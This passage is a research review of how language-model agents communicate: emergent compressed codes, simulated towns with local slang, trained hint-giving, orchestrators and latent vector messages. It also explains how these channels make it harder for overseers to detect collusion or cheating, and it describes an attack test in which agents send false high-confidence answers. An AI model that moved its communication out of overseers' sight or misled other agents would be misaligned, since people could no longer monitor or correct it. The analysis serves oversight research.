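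The agents start in plain English and play repeated rounds. According to a news report, *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), one instruction began as a full English sentence and shrank to "@D8fB" over several rounds. The other agent still understood and acted on it. Nobody had told the agents to encode their messages, and there were no onlookers to hide them from. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe the resulting languages as incomprehensible to people but compositional, with parts that the agents could combine into new forms.

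These codes did not come from reward training, since the models were already trained and their weights did not change between rounds. The agents shortened their messages because the task made long ones risky and because they could take earlier rounds into account.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues identify three conditions for a new language to develop. First, the agents must be under pressure to communicate efficiently, because English already works and they otherwise have little reason to develop a new code. Second, they must have a "postmortem" between rounds to discuss what happened and agree on conventions. They can do this because they already share a language, unlike the speechless elders whom Russell thought it absurd to imagine agreeing on the meaning of a word. Third, the models must be strong. Weaker models did not develop new languages, though they could learn one that already existed.

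New agents learned the codes just by taking part in conversations that used them. Chauhan and Bera's vehicles had fixed networks that couldn't adapt to an unfamiliar sender. A language model can work out an unfamiliar code from examples, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that newcomers take an active role in doing so. An arbitrary convention is therefore less of a barrier between language models, and it can spread more easily, including to agents that couldn't have invented it.

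The three conditions come from controlled experiments, which are much better evidence about causes than reports of what agents happened to do. They still might not hold for every task. For example, agents that can chat freely while they work may not need a separate stage for agreeing on conventions. The kind of pressure probably matters too. Language models process text in tokens, and many common English words are a single token, so a string like "@D8fB" may take as many tokens as a short English phrase. A limit on tokens might therefore encourage terse English more than such strings.

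According to Schmidt Sciences, people who monitor such teams find it harder to detect cheating or collusion and to work out how a team arrived at an answer, and a person can't take over from an agent without understanding the earlier messages. A complete record could help with all three problems. If the agents agree on a convention in English during a postmortem, for example, the record contains a definition that someone who reads only the later rounds will miss.

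### Eighty agents in simulated towns

Emergence, an AI company in New York, observed agents in a much less restricted setting. It placed 80 agents in eight simulated towns for 16 days, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026). Seven towns each ran on a single model, and the eighth used several. The agents had jobs, memories, money, votes and reputations, and could use more than 120 tools.

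The agents soon developed their own expressions. In the mixed town, "cold read", which appeared 1,472 times, came to mean a check by someone with no stake in the outcome. An agent running on Claude wrote of "a paper that ate three cold hands", meaning one that had survived three independent reviews. SmarterArticles argues that this is compression rather than a cipher, because someone who knows the expression can work out the sentence.

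In the first days, human reviewers could not follow about 55% of messages from Gemini agents, 50% from agents on OpenAI's model, over 40% from Claude agents and 20% from DeepSeek agents. Messages from Qwen and Mistral agents remained mostly readable. But Mistral agents used the phrase "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times, to mean that the town records what agents do and that their reputations will depend on it. A reader could follow the English and still miss that meaning, so the share of unreadable messages doesn't measure how many local conventions a town has.

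In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, Baronchelli (2026) notes that nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for doing so, and that Emergence ran each town only once. The observations therefore show that language models can develop and spread local expressions over days of free interaction, but not how reliably this happens.

These town results are even weaker evidence about causes. The gap between 55% for Gemini and 20% for DeepSeek may reflect a difference between the models, or a chance event in one town that the agents then built on. Ten agents in a town aren't ten independent observations, because they copy each other. SmarterArticles suggests that the agents talked so much about trust because they had reputations to lose. This is plausible, but testing it would require a second set of towns without reputations.

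A message that reviewers couldn't follow might use a local convention, reflect a style typical of that model, or mean very little. Baronchelli mentions that some messages used technical jargon without a clear referent. One could distinguish these cases by showing the message to another agent from the same town and to a fresh copy of the same model. If only the town's agent responds appropriately, the message probably relies on a local convention. If the fresh copy does too, the town's history isn't needed to explain the message. If neither does, the message may not mean much. By late September 2026, Emergence had published replays of the towns but not the full transcripts, so outsiders could not yet analyse the language this way.

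The press coverage went further than the evidence. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) presents the expressions as secret, and Fernández de Lis's headline, *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (2026), suggests an intention to exclude people. Baronchelli replies that no one has shown that the agents deliberately hid their conversations or invented an entirely new language.

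*Import AI 472* (Baronchelli and Clark, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents have used shared message boards to communicate with each other during tasks. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026), a study of hidden signalling, found that language models react to each other's number-only messages, which are hard for people to interpret.

Controlled experiments make it more likely that the expressions in Emergence's towns weren't a fluke. Baronchelli and others have studied the Naming Game, in which members of a group meet in pairs, each proposes a name for something, and they learn from whether the names match. No member can see what the whole group is doing. Groups of simple simulated agents settled on a shared name, and so did groups of people who were rewarded for matching. Language models also formed shared conventions in a related game. A group of models could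 develop a bias towards one option that the individual models didn't have, and later work found that changing the group's size could strengthen or reverse a bias. Testing a single agent is therefore not enough to predict which convention a group will adopt.

### Selecting codes while the model stays fixed

A score can also shape a code without changing the model that uses it. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) starts with a pool of symbolic notations for reasoning, which agents add to, criticise and modify. The procedure favours notations that lead to correct answers in few tokens, uses the survivors to revise the pool, and repeats. Adding agents widens the search, but the model that answers the questions remains frozen.

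This resembles reward training in that success determines what is kept. But the feedback changes a written set of symbols and rules, which people can inspect, replace or delete without retraining the model.

The selection can work against readability, whereas the guide and driver's reward does not depend on it. If the score also penalizes tokens, a notation that includes explanations scores lower than an equally accurate one that leaves them out. Between two notations of the same length and accuracy, the score does not favor the more readable one.

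### Rewarding hints that help the listener

In TalkMesh, a system of small language models that solve problems together, reward does change how the agents communicate. Turkcan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models*, gives all the agents the same frozen base model and adds two small trainable parts. One estimates how likely a solution is to be correct. The other, the talk policy, writes hints and revises answers. The agents work through a problem as follows:

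1. Each agent proposes a solution on its own, using the base model.
2. The first trainable part gives each solution a confidence score between 0 and 1.
3. The agent with the highest score writes a hint of at most 112 tokens. Its prompt asks for the key idea, the critical step and the final answer.
4. Every other agent whose score is below 0.5, or that has no answer, reads the hint and writes a revision. It keeps the revision only if that scores higher than its original solution.
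5. The agents take a vote in which each answer counts in proportion to its confidence score. They can do this without a coordinator, by repeatedly averaging their tallies with their neighbours'.

During training, the speaker writes four alternative hints for each problem, and every listener writes a revision in response to each. Count a correct solution as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If $u_i$ is the value of listener $i$'s original solution and $v_i^g$ the value of its revision after hint $g$, the listener's reward is

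$$v_i^g-u_i.$$

Correcting a wrong answer scores +1, making a right one wrong scores −1, and anything else scores 0. The hint's reward $R_g$ is the average of these scores over its listeners.

Suppose there are three listeners, and only the third starts with a correct answer. Here is what four hints might do.

| Hint | First listener | Second listener | Third listener | Reward for the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
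| A | corrected | still wrong | still right | 1/3 |
| B | corrected | corrected | spoiled | 1/3 |
| C | still wrong | still wrong | still right | 0 |
| D | still wrong | still wrong | spoiled | −1/3 |

The average reward is 1/12. Training therefore makes hints like A and B more likely and hints like C and D less likely, although C did no harm.

Unlike Jaques and colleagues' influence bonus, TalkMesh's reward is positive only for changes that make answers correct. A hint that persuades three listeners to abandon correct answers has a lot of influence but receives a reward of −1.

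The reward doesn't require hints to remain readable. The speaker and the listeners also share one talk policy, so a private code could spread to both sides in the same update. Turkcan adds a penalty for departing from the base model's wording:

$$0.1\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\|\,M),$$

where $T$ is the talk policy and $M$ the base model. Training lasted only 60 steps, which also left little time for drift. Because of the penalty and the instructions about what a hint should contain, task reward alone did not shape the messages.

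The table gives the share of 200 maths problems that 32 agents solved. MATH-500 and GSM8K are standard collections of such problems.

| Base model and problems | Majority vote | Weighted vote, no messages | Untrained talk | Trained talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B, MATH-500 | 0.492 | 0.590 | 0.660 | 0.722 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | 0.378 | 0.417 | 0.450 | 0.463 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, GSM8K | 0.568 | 0.655 | 0.680 | 0.705 |

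In the first row, accuracy is 0.230 higher with trained talk than with the majority vote. The weighted vote accounts for 0.098 of this gain, and hints and revisions from the untrained model account for another 0.070. Training the talk policy added the remaining 0.062, only about a quarter of the total. In the second row, training added 0.013, equivalent to fewer than three problems out of 200.

Even that quarter may not be due entirely to better hints. The same talk policy writes the revisions, so training could have made the agents better at correcting their work whatever the hint contained. The weighted vote is also an imperfect silent baseline, because agents in that condition don't get to revise. A team trained to revise without hints would be a better comparison. Some listeners may also have copied the final answer from the hint, which would still be useful communication but wouldn't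 show that they had understood the key step.

In Turkcan's tests in other tasks, messages improved decisions when one agent lacked information that another could supply. In two grid tasks where each agent could already see what it needed, scores with and without messages were within one standard error of each other. The same pattern appeared with learned codes in Lowe and colleagues' matrix games and Chauhan and Bera's tests with humanoids.

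Turkcan also tested false messages. Four of eight agents submitted the same wrong answer with a claimed confidence of 0.99, and sent a hint supporting it if they became the speaker. With Qwen3.5-0.8B, the accuracy of majority voting fell to zero. The full system still solved 0.507 of problems, down from 0.667 without the attack. It partly withstood the attack because agents scored every solution themselves instead of trusting the claimed confidence, and still rejected revisions that scored lower. Checking messages against the problem gave some protection without requiring agents to infer the sender's intent.

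### Training an agent to manage others

In many newer systems, one language model acts as an orchestrator that splits a task into parts, starts other agents to work on them and combines the results. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start an agent, whom to give a task to, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. Deciding whom to give a task to is a form of targeting, but the orchestrator can also create the recipient. In a collection of 84 works up to early May 2026, Zhang found no method that explicitly used reinforcement learning to train the decision to stop.

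The clearest public example of a trained orchestrator is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Zhang cites Moonshot's figures of up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps, which rose to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps in K2.6.

According to its report on K2.5, Moonshot didn't rely on task success alone because an orchestrator tends to fall back on doing everything itself, one step after another. The company added a reward for starting sub-agents in parallel and another for sub-tasks that the sub-agents finish. Without the second reward, the orchestrator could collect the first by starting many agents with nothing useful to do. The weights on both rewards shrink to zero during training, so by the end only task success is rewarded.

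An orchestrator that never delegates gets no evidence that delegating can help. Eccles and colleagues' agents had a similar problem with signalling. In both cases, the designers reward the behaviour itself, temporarily or permanently, so that the agents try it. The orchestrator therefore works in parallel partly because Moonshot rewarded it for doing so, and we can't treat this as something it discovered from task success.

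These rewards concern how the agents divide the work, not the words they use. Moonshot also kept the sub-agents' networks fixed while the orchestrator learned, so the sub-agents couldn't learn a private code through training. This gave the orchestrator a reason to write instructions an ordinary language model can follow. The sub-agents could still pick up a convention from the text of their instructions.

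It is hard to tell which messages deserve credit for a team's success. Suppose an orchestrator consults ten sub-agents, nine return useful results, one returns an error, and the final answer is correct. A single shared reward encourages all ten messages, including the error. Only two of the 84 works in Zhang's collection assign feedback to individual messages, and only one explicitly estimates what would have happened with a different message. TalkMesh, which came later, compares four hints for the same problem. This is practical because the listeners reply immediately. In a run of 1,500 steps, a message might not affect the result until much later, and repeating the run for every alternative message would take far more computing.

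Seeing agents coordinate in a commercial product also doesn't reveal how the developer trained them. Zhang notes that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both run agents in parallel, but that the companies' public documents don't disclose whether they used reinforcement learning to teach coordination. Instructions and surrounding software could produce the same behaviour.

### Messages without words

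Language-model agents can also send each other numbers from inside their networks instead of text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 works on these latent messages, which come in three main kinds.

- **Embeddings** are the vectors that represent tokens at a model's input. A method called CIPHER sends a weighted average of them. If the guide's network gives "north" a probability of 0.6 and "east" 0.4, ordinary text might contain only "north". CIPHER sends $0.6\,e_{\text{north}}+0.4\,e_{\text{east}}$, where $e$ is a word's embedding, so the driver also receives the guide's uncertainty.
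- **Hidden states** are vectors from further inside the network. They contain intermediate results of the sender's processing, which the receiver adds to its own.
- **Key-value caches** are the stored results of processing a text, for every token and every layer. A receiver that gets the sender's cache can continue as if it had read the same text itself.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues' agents also broadcast their hidden states, but they learned from the task what to put in them. Several newer methods need no additional training because they reuse vectors the language model already computes. Their messages are unreadable because the designer chose that channel, not because of any reward.

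The main attraction of sending hidden states instead of text is efficiency. With text, the sender has to generate its message one token at a time, and the receiver then has to process it again. Liu also compares their capacities, at about 15 to 17 bits for a token and more than 40,000 for a hidden state. This comparison makes text look worse than it is, since agents can send many tokens, and about 2,500 would match the raw capacity of one hidden state. Chauhan and Bera's theorem also implies that extra capacity is useful only if the receiver needs the extra information.

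When agents communicate through latent channels, people lose the written record. Liu calls these channels opaque and says they are harder to inspect and secure. The channels also depend on the design of the models, since the receiver must share the sender's internal representation or be able to convert it. This restricts which unfamiliar agents can join a conversation, as a private code does.

Looking up the nearest word would not solve the problem. In the CIPHER example, "north" might be the closest match to the mixed vector, but translating the vector as "north" would omit the 0.4 for "east". Researchers could still use probes and swapping tests, as they do with other learned messages.

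Liu describes a compromise in which agents send each other latent messages but use text for anything people need to check, such as final answers and justifications. This keeps some of the speed of latent communication. However, a readable justification may not match the latent messages that influenced the result. To check whether it does, researchers would have to change a latent message and see whether the answer and the justification change with it.

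### What a message format leaves open

Engineers are again writing standards so that agents from different developers can work together. One is Agent2Agent, a protocol Google introduced in 2025. An agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills and how to reach it. Messages can contain text, files or structured data, and they have identifiers that link them to a task. Each task has a status, such as "working" or "completed".

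This lets a program easily check that a message has the required fields and belongs to a particular task. The program can also record which agent contacted which, so delivery by name doesn't have to be learned or inferred from attention weights, as it was in TarMAC.

But the text inside a valid message can mean whatever the sender and receiver have come to use it for. If two agents from Emergence's mixed town used the protocol, "please give this a cold read" would pass every format check, but the agents' owners would still need to know its local meaning. "@D8fB" would pass too. Even a latent message could travel as data in a correctly labelled field if the receiving software could handle it.

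FIPA's older language had the same gap. The gap is less of an obstacle at the start for language models, because two agents that have never interacted can usually begin in ordinary English. It reappears if their usage changes as they work together.

Developers can narrow it by agreeing on structured data for the important parts of a message. If the guide must fill in a "sector" field with one of four values, the driver's software can reject anything else, and "east" will have a published definition. But the software can't confirm from the format that the goal is in the east, or that the driver will go there. If the message also has a free-text comment field, the agents can develop a new convention in that field.
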